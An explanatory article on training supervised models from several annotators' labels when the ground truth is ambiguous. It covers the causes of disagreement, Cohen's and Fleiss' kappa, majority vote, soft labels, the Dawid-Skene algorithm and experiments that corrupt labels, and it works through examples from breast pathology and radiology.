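# Training supervised models on several independent annotators when the ground truth is ambiguous

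## Why annotators disagree and how their labels are used

Supervised learning builds a computer model from examples that people have labelled. An annotator assigns a label to each item, such as an X-ray, a sentence or a photograph. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure treats every label as correct, but in many tasks competent annotators label the same item differently, so developers have to choose which labels to train on. They can rely on one expert, which is the simplest choice, or collect labels from several annotators who work independently.

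In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked thirteen specialist breast pathologists in the UK and Ireland whether each of ten slides showed atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal without being cancer. On the fourth slide, seven answered yes and six answered no. Under British screening guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with flat epithelial atypia, the type in question, has a further biopsy procedure and, if that finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years. The researchers chose all ten slides because they were difficult, so a 7–6 split is not typical of everyday work.

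Suppose this slide enters a training set with the label "atypia" because the hospital's one annotator was among the seven. The model outputs a probability of atypia, and the training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. The penalty is 0.62 at a probability of 0.54 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training pushes the model towards certainty on a slide that divided the specialists almost evenly. If the hospital had hired one of the other six, the same slide would have pushed the model just as hard in the opposite direction.

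### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from slips, which happen when an annotator is tired, clicks the wrong box or skims the text. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classes this as random disagreement, as opposed to systematic disagreement, which would recur if the same people did the work again. Slips are common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on language data, cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. Researchers can detect slips by giving an annotator the same item twice, but they rarely do. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report such a test.

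Annotators can also disagree because of personal bias, which is more consistent. For example, one radiologist consistently calls borderline cases positive, while another calls them negative. In El Sheikh's study, one of the thirteen pathologists disagreed with most of the others across the set. A model trained on a single annotator's labels cannot separate that person's habits from the task itself, because both are equally regular in the labels.

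Other disagreements arise because the annotators lack information. Sometimes the instructions are missing a rule. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", in which one annotator may mark "Berlin" as a place and another as an organisation. A line in the instructions would settle the matter. At other times the item itself is incomplete. Whether a message containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text alone. Harvey and colleagues separate these two cases because better instructions fix the first, while the second needs better data.

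Two older studies of borderline breast lesions give a rough indication of how much instructions can reduce disagreement. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy*, a review of breast cancer research, compares them in a table. In one study, there was no slide on which all five pathologists agreed. In the other, six pathologists first received standard criteria and training, and all six agreed on 58% of the slides. The two groups read different slides, so the criteria and training may not account for the whole difference.

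Finally, some items have no single right answer. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe a street photograph whose official label is "inside city". One annotator chose that label and two chose "tall building", and it is hard to call either answer wrong. Annotators also disagree over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and more detailed guidelines did not eliminate the hard cases. The fourth breast slide may belong here too. Some pathologists took the cells' loss of regular orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as evidence against atypia. Later surgery found nothing malignant, but atypia describes how cells look, so that outcome does not show which group was right.

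How much disagreement each cause explains varies by task, and few studies have measured it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites one that did, for two datasets in which people compare answers from AI systems. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Managers often assume that error explains most disagreement. Harvey and colleagues describe projects that treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Withholding pay does not fix unclear instructions or items that lack the necessary information. They add that the annotator's identity can also cause problems. If a project wants to know what people prefer, a label from an AI model is the wrong kind of label, however sensible it looks.

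### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each handed out labels at random in his or her usual proportions. Imagine that annotators A and B each label the same 100 slides:

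| | B: atypia | B: no atypia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: atypia | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no atypia | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 60 = 80 slides, so pₒ is 0.80. Each finds atypia in 30% of slides. By chance they would both answer yes on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of slides and both answer no on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes pₑ 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

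Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators. It takes the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item, averages those shares, and compares the average with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label is used overall. On the fourth breast slide, for example, thirteen pathologists form 78 pairs, of which 36 agree. Over all ten slides, El Sheikh and colleagues report 64% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22.

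Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the percentage of agreement stays the same. If A and B both found atypia on 5 slides, both found none on 75, and disagreed on the other 20, with each finding atypia on 10 of them, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would drop to 0.22. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater Reliability*, cites a comparison of human and automated checks on laboratory samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555. McHugh also doubts the assumption that annotators guess, which underlies kappa's correction for chance, since trained annotators seldom do, and recommends reporting both percentage agreement and kappa.

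Researchers also disagree on what counts as a good kappa, so it is safer to compare the values than the verbal ratings attached to them. El Sheikh and colleagues call anything from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", whereas McHugh regards every value below 0.60 as inadequate.

### How far doctors agree

Medical researchers have measured agreement more often than researchers in most other fields, and the results are discouraging. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), a study of intensive care, collects figures from several specialties in its introduction. The figure for depression and the two highest values below come from *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, which tested the diagnoses in the American psychiatric manual.

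| Judgement | Type of kappa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, from chest X-ray reports | Cohen's | 0.085 |
| Major depressive disorder | Intraclass | 0.28 |
| Proliferative breast lesions | Fleiss' | 0.34 |
| Periodic discharges in brain recordings (EEG) | Cohen's, average over pairs | 0.38 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Intraclass | 0.67 |
| Major neurocognitive disorder | Intraclass | 0.78 |

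Nine pathologists read 81 slides of breast tissue. All nine agreed on 32% of the slides, at least eight agreed on 52%, and at least seven agreed on 63%.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because the studies use different versions of kappa on different mixes of patients. Sylolypavan and colleagues also chose their examples to show that experts differ. In the psychiatric trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, so the patient may have told them different things. Agreement also varies with the setting, and kappa for depression ranged from 0.13 at one American site to 0.42 at another. It also depends on how finely the categories are divided. In *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, radiologists sorted mammograms into four density categories, with median kappas between 0.28 and 0.55 depending on the category. Merging the four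 categories into two raised kappa by 0.20 on average.

Still, the low values are too common to dismiss. For several of these judgements, a hospital that trains a model on one specialist's labels would have received noticeably different labels from another specialist.

### Turning several labels into a training target

A developer with several labels for an item must decide what the model should learn from them. Uma and colleagues note that most large language datasets used two or three experts per item and then settled on one label. Other methods exist, and each gives a different result for the fourth breast slide.

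Majority vote keeps only the most common answer, so the slide is labeled "atypia" and the training data look exactly as they would if all thirteen pathologists had agreed.

A consensus-of-n rule requires more than a bare majority. If a positive label needs at least nine of thirteen votes, the slide is labeled "no atypia". Some developers instead discard any item on which neither answer reaches the threshold, which leaves fewer but cleaner labels. In the study with nine pathologists, requiring unanimity would keep only 32% of the slides, while requiring seven to agree would keep 63%. The discarded slides are the difficult ones, so the model isn't trained on them, and filtering the test set the same way makes any model look better than it is.

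Soft labels preserve the split between annotators. If 7 of 13 annotators choose one answer for a tissue slide and 6 choose the other, the training target for the first answer is 7/13, or about 0.54, and the training penalty is lowest when the model outputs that probability. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer but not why they chose it, so a 7–6 split produces the same label whether it came from slips or from real ambiguity in the tissue.

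A model can also have one output per annotator, each trained to predict that person's labels, and the developer combines the predictions afterwards. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2018 model by Guan and colleagues that learns how much weight to give each annotator's output on each item. Separate outputs let researchers inspect each annotator's biases, but the model needs enough labels from every annotator to learn that person's habits. The next section explains how other methods can estimate each annotator's accuracy without a gold standard.

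Adjudication sends disagreements back to people, who discuss them or defer to a senior colleague. El Sheikh and colleagues held two adjudication meetings, after which the vote on the fourth slide had gone from 7–6 in favour of atypia to 3–6 against. Only nine pathologists voted the second time, so it is possible that nobody changed their mind and four of the seven who had voted for atypia were missing. The vote on the seventh slide went from 10–3 in favour to 3–6 against, so at least three people must have switched sides. Discussion can correct a slip or bring out an overlooked detail, but it can also let a persuasive colleague sway the others, and the final vote doesn't show which happened.

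### Several labels per item, or several annotators per dataset

"Several annotators" can mean that several people label every item, or that the developer divides the items among several people and each item gets a single label. Many projects mix the two. One dataset of Twitter posts that Uma and colleagues describe drew on 177 annotators but guaranteed only five labels for each word. The breast density study used seven radiologists and assigned three of them to each of ten groups of 200 patients.

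Researchers can calculate kappa, take a vote or build a soft label only when annotators share items, because disagreement isn't visible when each item has one label. Dividing the items among annotators can still dilute personal bias, since the model fits labels from people with different habits and tends towards their average. It also costs no more than hiring one annotator for the whole set. The averaging fails when the division follows some feature of the items. For example, if one radiologist labels all the images from one hospital, the model can learn that radiologist's habits as though they were facts about that hospital's patients.

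The two arrangements also complicate comparisons. Five labels on each of 1,000 items require as many judgements as one label on each of 5,000. If an experiment gives the consensus model five times as many labels as the single-expert model, any advantage the consensus model shows may come from the extra labels, regardless of who supplied them.

### Two claims to test

Two claims support using several annotators. The first is that the resulting model is more robust, meaning that its performance holds up better when the patients, the hospital or the person judging its answers changes. The second is that models which learn from disagreement can even outperform models trained on cleaner data, and Harvey and colleagues mention research suggesting this. A fair comparison needs a reference standard that favours neither model, and a majority vote of the annotators whose labels trained the consensus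 model would favour that model.

The other claim is that extra annotators provide a check on the model using labels it was not trained on. A model trained on one expert can match that expert's labels perfectly while copying all of the expert's biases, which a second annotator's labels might expose. This works only if the second annotator's labels stay out of training and the two annotators make different mistakes. All thirteen pathologists found atypia on the sixth breast slide and none found it on the third. Such complete agreement makes a personal bias an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out an error that all thirteen share.

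## What theory says several independent labels can correct

Extra annotators remove some kinds of error and leave others untouched, and a simple equation separates the two. Suppose radiologists score how suspicious a spot on a scan looks, from 0 to 100. The score that radiologist j gives scan i is the sum of four parts:

yᵢⱼ = tᵢ + sᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here tᵢ is the scan's true score. The shared error sᵢ depends on the scan and affects every radiologist alike, as when an old scar looks like a tumour to everyone. The personal bias bⱼ depends on the radiologist and stays the same from scan to scan. The slip eᵢⱼ is random and varies with each reading. If the whole profession scores too high, that counts as shared error, so personal biases average zero across all radiologists.

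A model that learns from many similar scans ends up close to the average of their scores. If K radiologists each score the same N scans, the expected squared error of that average is

s² + β²/K + ε²/(K × N)

where β is the typical size of a personal bias and ε the typical size of a slip. More scans shrink only the last term. More radiologists shrink the last two, and nothing in the formula shrinks s². The table takes a typical bias of 10 points, a typical slip of 15 and a shared error of 5.

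| Arrangement | Scores collected | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, 100 scans | 100 | 11.3 |
| One radiologist, 1,000 scans | 1,000 | 11.2 |
| Five radiologists, 20 scans each | 100 | 6.9 |
| Five radiologists, the same 100 scans | 500 | 6.7 |
| 100 radiologists, the same 100 scans | 10,000 | 5.1 |

Giving a single radiologist ten times as many scans barely reduces the error, because the slips have already averaged out and more scans don't reduce the radiologist's bias. Dividing 100 scans at random among five radiologists cuts the error from 11.3 to 6.9 with no extra judgements. Having all five score every scan takes five times as many judgements and lowers the error by only another 0.2 points. Even with a hundred radiologists, the error cannot fall below 5.

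Disagreement can be measured only on items that more than one annotator labels, so a project can give everyone a common set and divide the rest. The size of the common set limits how precisely the project can estimate the agreement rate. If two annotators agree on 80% of items overall, the standard error of the estimate is about 6 percentage points with a common set of 50 items and about 3 with a set of 200.

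When the label is yes or no, annotators' personal biases act as different thresholds for answering yes. A radiologist with a low threshold for reporting a tumour raises more false alarms but misses fewer tumours than one with a high threshold. Researchers therefore describe an annotator by two numbers: sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases the annotator labels positive, and specificity, the share of truly negative cases the annotator labels negative.

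### How much a majority vote gains

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). With five such annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that, in general, if voters are independent and better than chance, a large enough majority is almost always right.

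This result depends mostly on the annotators being independent. The table compares it with two other cases in which each annotator is still right 80% of the time. In the "copying" case, all annotators give the same answer on a random half of the items, as if they had copied it, and judge the rest independently. In the "misleading items" case, each annotator is right on 90% of the answers for four items in five, but on only 40% for the remaining fifth.

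| Annotators | Independent | Copying | Misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

When some items are misleading, the majority vote becomes more accurate up to five annotators and then less accurate. Additional votes make the majority more likely to be right on ordinary items but more likely to be wrong on misleading ones, until a huge panel does no better than one person. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) illustrates the problem with a picture of a jaguar for which the majority vote of eight annotators is "leopard".

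A standard formula turns correlation into an effective number of annotators. If the errors of any two annotators have correlation r, the variance of the average of K of them is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K times the variance of one. For independent annotators that factor would be 1/K, so the K annotators are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent ones. Five annotators with r = 0.5 count as 1.7, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r, which is 2. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models and found that they counted as about 2.2.

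In the equation for the radiologists' scores, r is the fraction of total error variance that comes from shared error. It grows with the training set, because slips average out over many scans and shared error makes up more of the remaining variance. Five of those radiologists are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones on a single scan, but to only 2.8 once the slips have averaged out.

The effective number describes the average of several scores, but it only partly predicts how accurate a vote will be. In the table, errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the copying case and only 0.25 in the misleading case, yet a very large panel does worse in the misleading case. A vote's accuracy also depends on whether the shared errors fall on items where most annotators are wrong.

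A majority vote among independent annotators can be less accurate than a single good expert. If an expert is right 95% of the time and two novices are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right only 88.9% of the time, because the novices sometimes outvote the expert. A weighted vote avoids this. If errors are independent and equally likely whichever of the two answers is correct, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). That gives the expert 2.94 and each novice 0.85, so it takes four novices to overrule the expert. To set these weights, a developer must know each annotator's accuracy, but ambiguous tasks often have no answer key for measuring it.

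### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

How often three annotators agree with each other is enough to provide that information. The simplest version of the method requires that the question have two possible answers, that the annotators' errors be independent, and that each annotator be equally likely to err whichever answer is correct. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive it for computer classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, but the same algebra applies to people.

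Call the annotators A, B and C, and their accuracies p(A), p(B) and p(C). A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement(A, B) = p(A) × p(B) + (1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B))

Now define q = 2p − 1 for each annotator, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation then simplifies to

2 × agreement(A, B) − 1 = q(A) × q(B)

The other two pairs give q(A) × q(C) and q(B) × q(C). Multiplying the two products that contain q(A) and dividing by the third gives q(A)².

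Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products q(A)q(B), q(A)q(C) and q(B)q(C) are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So q(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes q(A) 0.8 and A's accuracy 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, without using any known correct answers.

The square root could also be negative, which would make all three annotators worse than chance. Their agreement rates cannot rule this out, because three people who are always wrong agree as often as three who are always right. The developer has to assume that the annotators do better than chance.

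These figures are long-run rates, and a real sample adds noise. With 200 common items, chance typically moves the estimate of A's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and with 2,000 items by about 2. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects that the formula's square root need not be a ratio of whole numbers, whereas an annotator's accuracy on a finite set of items always is. This matters for anyone who wants the exact score on one particular test, but less for someone estimating an annotator's general accuracy.

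Two annotators are not enough to work out how accurate each one is, because their rate of agreement gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. A second annotator can therefore reveal a disagreement with the first but can't show which of them is right.

### When annotators share errors

When annotators' errors are not independent, the method gives wrong accuracy estimates without any warning. Suppose A, B and C still have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but A and B trained at the same hospital and make many of the same mistakes. They are both wrong on 7% of items, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent, and their agreement rises from 74% to 84%. C's agreement with each of them stays the same. The formula now gives accuracies of 0.98 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.67 for C, which overrates the two annotators who share errors and underrates the one whose errors are independent.

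The wrong accuracies also affect the labels. If both answers are equally common, then on items where A and B agree and C dissents, a weighted vote using those accuracies would be 99.2% confident in A and B's answer, but that answer is right only 82.5% of the time.

Platanios and colleagues recognise that annotators' errors usually overlap. If errors are not independent, three annotators have seven unknown error rates, including the rates at which they err together, but their agreements give only four equations. The researchers therefore choose the solution in which the errors are as independent as possible. On two real datasets, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. However, the rule does not correct the example above, because the accuracies 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67 fit all the agreements with fully independent errors, so the rule would choose them too.

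A fourth annotator, D, can expose the problem. If errors are independent, the A–B product times the C–D product equals the A–C product times the B–D product, because each side contains every annotator's q once. With a D who is right 75% of the time, the two sides are 0.136 and 0.096, and the mismatch points to a dependent pair. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe a general statistical test of this kind for four or more observers. They warn that the test may miss dependence and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as observers who improve during the study.

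No such test can find an error that all annotators share. Suppose 10% of the items look like the opposite of what they are, and A, B, C and D make independent errors in reporting what an item looks like. They agree as often as they would if no items were misleading. The formula still gives A, B and C accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these measure how often each annotator reports an item's appearance correctly. They match the truth only 82%, 74% and 66% of the time. Adding a hundred more annotators with the same weakness would leave the estimates just as wrong, and only evidence from another source, such as a biopsy, would reveal the error.

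If developers know which annotators share errors, they can discount the repeated evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of annotators that measures how strongly their answers are correlated. They construct a case with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence assigns almost all the probability to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each annotator. They also prove that in some settings such a method keeps making errors however many annotators are added, while a method that uses the correct dependence makes almost none. In practice, developers have to estimate the pair terms, and there are 10 for five annotators and 190 for twenty.

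### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The three-annotator formula also assumes that annotators err equally often on both answers. This is rarely true in medicine. In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three experienced readers independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Readers 1 and 3 agreed on 96% of the men, and each agreed with reader 2 on 93%. From these figures, the formula gives accuracies of 98%, 95% and 98%. But because the condition was rare, a reader could miss many cases and still score well.

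Separating three readers' missed cases from their false alarms requires estimating seven numbers: a sensitivity and a specificity for each reader, and the share of men who have the condition. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that the pattern of answers from three independent classifiers leaves exactly two solutions for these numbers. One is the true solution, and the other swaps "has the condition" with "does not have the condition".

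Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find such numbers for any set of annotators, including when there are more than two possible answers. Their algorithm, which they describe as "slow but sure", goes round a loop:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates, along with how common each label is.
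3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to annotators who now seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Walter and Irwig fitted the same model to the X-rays. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases and wrongly reported it in 1% to 3.5% of the men without it. With these estimates, step 3 gives the following probabilities.

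| Who saw thickening | Men | Probability that it was there |
|---|---|---|
| All three readers | 34 | over 99.9% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| 1 only | 23 | 27% |
| 3 only | 21 | 27% |
| 2 only | 59 | 6% |
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0.1% |

A majority vote would treat the bottom four rows alike and record all those men as healthy. The model's probabilities for the 44 men whom only reader 1 or only reader 3 marked as positive add up to about 12 real cases. The model gives less weight to reader 2, who raises more false alarms. When step 2 is repeated, the probabilities add up to about 92 men with the condition, and reader 1 marked about 70 of them. That gives a sensitivity of 0.77, the same value used in the calculation, so the estimates have stopped changing.

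These estimates are rough because the miss rates have wide margins of error. Reader 2's rate of 36% has a standard error of 17 points. Estimating the seven numbers also uses up all the information in the data, leaving none to test the independence assumption. Walter and Irwig give three explanations for reader 2's poor figures. Reader 2 may be less accurate, may be using different criteria, or may only look worse because readers 1 and 3 share errors. The X-rays alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

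Dawid and Skene's algorithm therefore improves on a majority vote mainly when annotators differ in skill and err independently. Kohli tested the algorithm and votes weighted by accuracy on the nine AI models. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

### Learning the model and the annotators' accuracy together

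Dawid and Skene's algorithm uses only the labels, not the items themselves. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) combines it with training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The loop is the same except for two changes. Step 2 also trains the classifier on the current label probabilities, so an item with a 70% chance of being cancer counts as 70% positive. Step 3 uses the classifier's prediction for each item as its starting probability, instead of the overall share of positives. The classifier in effect becomes one more annotator, and the labels on one item can affect the estimates for similar items.

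The researchers tested this on 2,115 mammogram findings that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or harmless. They simulated five radiologists, two skilled and three barely better than chance. The best radiologist's labels carry about ten times the weight of the worst's. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random cancer above a random harmless finding.

| Labels used for training | Simulated radiologists, mammograms | Four real radiologists, breast MRI |
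|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.882 | 0.828 |
| Joint learning | 0.913 | 0.879 |
| Biopsy results | 0.915 | 0.909 |

On the mammograms, joint learning almost matched training on the biopsies. But the simulated radiologists made independent errors, as the method assumes, and the researchers measured the AUC on the same cases they had used for training. The MRI experiment is more informative because its radiologists were real and the researchers tested each lesion with a classifier trained on the others. It showed a larger gain over majority vote, but on only 75 lesions, 28 of them malignant. The method's estimates of the true labels were hardly better than the majority's, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.937.

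Raykar and colleagues admit in a footnote that independence "is not true in general". For example, almost all radiologists label an advanced cancer correctly because it is easy to see, while early cancers are hard for everyone. With joint learning, if the radiologists share an error that follows a visible feature of the scan, the classifier learns the error too, and its prediction then raises the probability of the wrong label. Raykar and colleagues also suggest using the estimated labels to evaluate classifiers, but this would not be an outside check on a classifier that helped to produce those labels.

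Because the classifier links similar items, annotators need to label fewer items in common. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, estimate annotators' skills from images that have only one label each. The labels alone can't determine these skills, because an accurate classifier with inaccurate annotators can fit them exactly as well as an inaccurate classifier with accurate annotators. Among the solutions that fit the labels equally well, they choose the one with the least accurate annotators. They prove that this recovers the true error rates if the classifier reproduces each annotator's pattern of labels and the annotators are, on average, right more often than they make any particular mistake. They also assume that annotators err independently of one another and that each annotator errs equally often on every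 image of the same class.

Newer methods drop some of these assumptions, either by letting accuracy vary with the item or by giving less weight to annotators whose labels resemble one another. The benefits so far are modest. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) estimated each item's difficulty and each annotator's ability, and compared several methods on six datasets with known answers. Some classifiers beat those trained on a majority vote at F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. No method significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The methods with the best F1 tended to have poor calibration.

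### When there is no single truth

All these calculations assume that each item has one correct label. If an item has no single correct label, the term t in the opening equation has no fixed value, and there is no longer a difference between a personal bias and a legitimate reading.

Suppose two pathologists follow one convention for borderline slides and a third follows another, and both conventions are defensible. The first two agree with each other on 90% of slides and with the third on 70%. The three-annotator formula gives each of the first two an accuracy of 95% and the third 72%. If the hospital had hired two people who followed the third pathologist's convention and one who followed the other, the figures would be reversed. The formula's accuracy figure therefore measures how close an annotator is to the most common convention in the group, which depends on whom the hospital recruited.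 The breast pathologists who disagreed over whether a loss of orientation in the cells counted for or against atypia were in a similar position. Walter and Irwig warn that observers who often disagree with the majority are not necessarily less accurate and may be using different criteria.

Researchers apply these methods to matters of judgement. *DAiSEE* (2016) used Dawid and Skene's algorithm to combine annotators' ratings of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people in video clips were, on four-level scales. If two annotators have different thresholds between "low" and "high" boredom, the algorithm treats one of them as making mistakes. It then gives that person's labels less weight on every clip, including those where their disagreement is reasonable.

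A developer can instead estimate the spread of opinion. More annotators improve this estimate too, but slowly. If the thirteen pathologists who split 7–6 on the fourth breast slide were a random sample of specialists, the standard error of the majority's share would be about 14 percentage points, so their votes don't show which view most specialists would take. Halving that error would require 52 pathologists.

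## Experiments that corrupt known labels on purpose

When the correct labels are unknown, researchers can't check whether extra annotators made a model more accurate. Some therefore start with data whose labels are almost certainly correct, such as images of digits that anyone can read. They replace some of the training labels with wrong ones, train a model on the result and score it on test images whose labels they left alone. Because they choose the number and kind of errors, they can measure how each affects the model's accuracy.

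### Random errors on handwritten digits

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) presented the model with one output per annotator in *Who Said What*. They used a standard set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They changed each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other nine digits at random. They did this once, before training, so each wrong label stayed the same throughout training. The last two columns below show the effect on 1,000 images of a 3.

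| Labels wrong | Test error | Labelled "3" | Labelled as each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.29% | 500 | 56 |
| 80% | 8.23% | 200 | 89 |

Guan and colleagues trained a network to classify images of digits with 80% of the training labels wrong, and it still classified almost 92% of the test images correctly. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, so "3" was still the most common label for images that look like a 3. If 90% were wrong, all ten labels would be equally common and the network would have nothing to learn from them. The test error rose sharply as the share of wrong labels approached 90%.

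They also worked out how many correct labels the corrupted ones were worth, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty before seeing any label is ln 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A correct label removes all of it. A label that is wrong 80% of the time leaves

−0.2 × ln 0.2 − 0.8 × ln(0.8/9) ≈ 2.26 nats

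and so removes only 0.044. The 60,000 corrupted labels should therefore be worth 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. By this measure one correct label is worth about 52 labels that are wrong 80% of the time, but only four or five that are wrong half the time.

Each image in this experiment had only one label, and the errors averaged out over many images, as slips do in the equation for the radiologists' scores. A developer worried only about slips could therefore label more images instead of hiring more annotators. But Guan and colleagues say their result holds only if the errors are random.

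### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Learning Image Labels On-the-Fly for Training Robust Classification Models*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated annotators with different habits. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and aeroplanes, and trained a separate model on each annotator's labels.

| Simulated annotator | Labels correct | Model correct on test images |
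|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 70% | 80.8% |
| Mixes up fixed pairs, such as cat and dog | 60% | 43.8% |
| Mixes up neighbouring classes in a list | 50% | 55.5% |
| Always wrong, in a consistent way | 0% | 2.5% |

The first model was more accurate than its labels, as in the digit experiment. The second was less accurate than its labels and less accurate than the third model, whose labels contained more errors. An annotator who calls 40% of cats "dog" gives every mislabeled cat the same wrong label, and cats and dogs already look alike. Cats still get the correct label 60% of the time, so a perfect learner with unlimited images could recover it, but this model did not.

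Mutual information predicts a model's accuracy only when the most common label for each kind of image is the right one. An annotator who consistently labels every cat "ship" and every ship "truck" is always wrong, but the labels still carry the full 2.3 nats because anyone who knew which label stood for which class could recover every true label. A model trained on these labels learns the wrong answers and reaches 2.5% accuracy, below the 10% it would get by guessing.

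Wang and colleagues then trained on all four of these annotators, plus a fifth whose errors were a mixture of the other four's. Their own method, which learns how much weight to give each annotator's label on each image, reached 67.7%. The method by Tanno and colleagues, which estimates each annotator's pattern of errors, reached 59.3%. Training on the best annotator alone did much better than either, at 80.8%. When annotators differ this much in quality, training on one good annotator can work better than training on all of them, although the developer would need to know which one to keep.

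In another experiment, they began with two annotators, the one who errs at random and the one who is always wrong. They then added the others one at a time, with error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Accuracy rose sharply when the third annotator joined. Two annotators are not enough to show which of them is right, as with the agreement formula in the previous section, but a third who is usually right will mostly agree with the better one.

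However, the third annotator also raised the share of correct labels, from 35% with two annotators to 47% with three at an error rate of 30%. The experiment has no comparison that separates this effect from the benefit of a third opinion, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Simulated radiologists with a one-sided bias

Radiologists' errors tend to lean in one direction, toward either false alarms or missed cases. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (*Tomography*, 2023) simulated this with chest X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia. It treated the original labels as correct and changed 5% to 25% of them in a training set of 1,000 images. Some versions of the training set contained only false alarms, some only missed cases, and some a mixture, which the paper called random error.

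The models' AUC fell by up to 14 percentage points, and the type of error made no significant difference. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered AUC by between 0.43 and 0.50 points.

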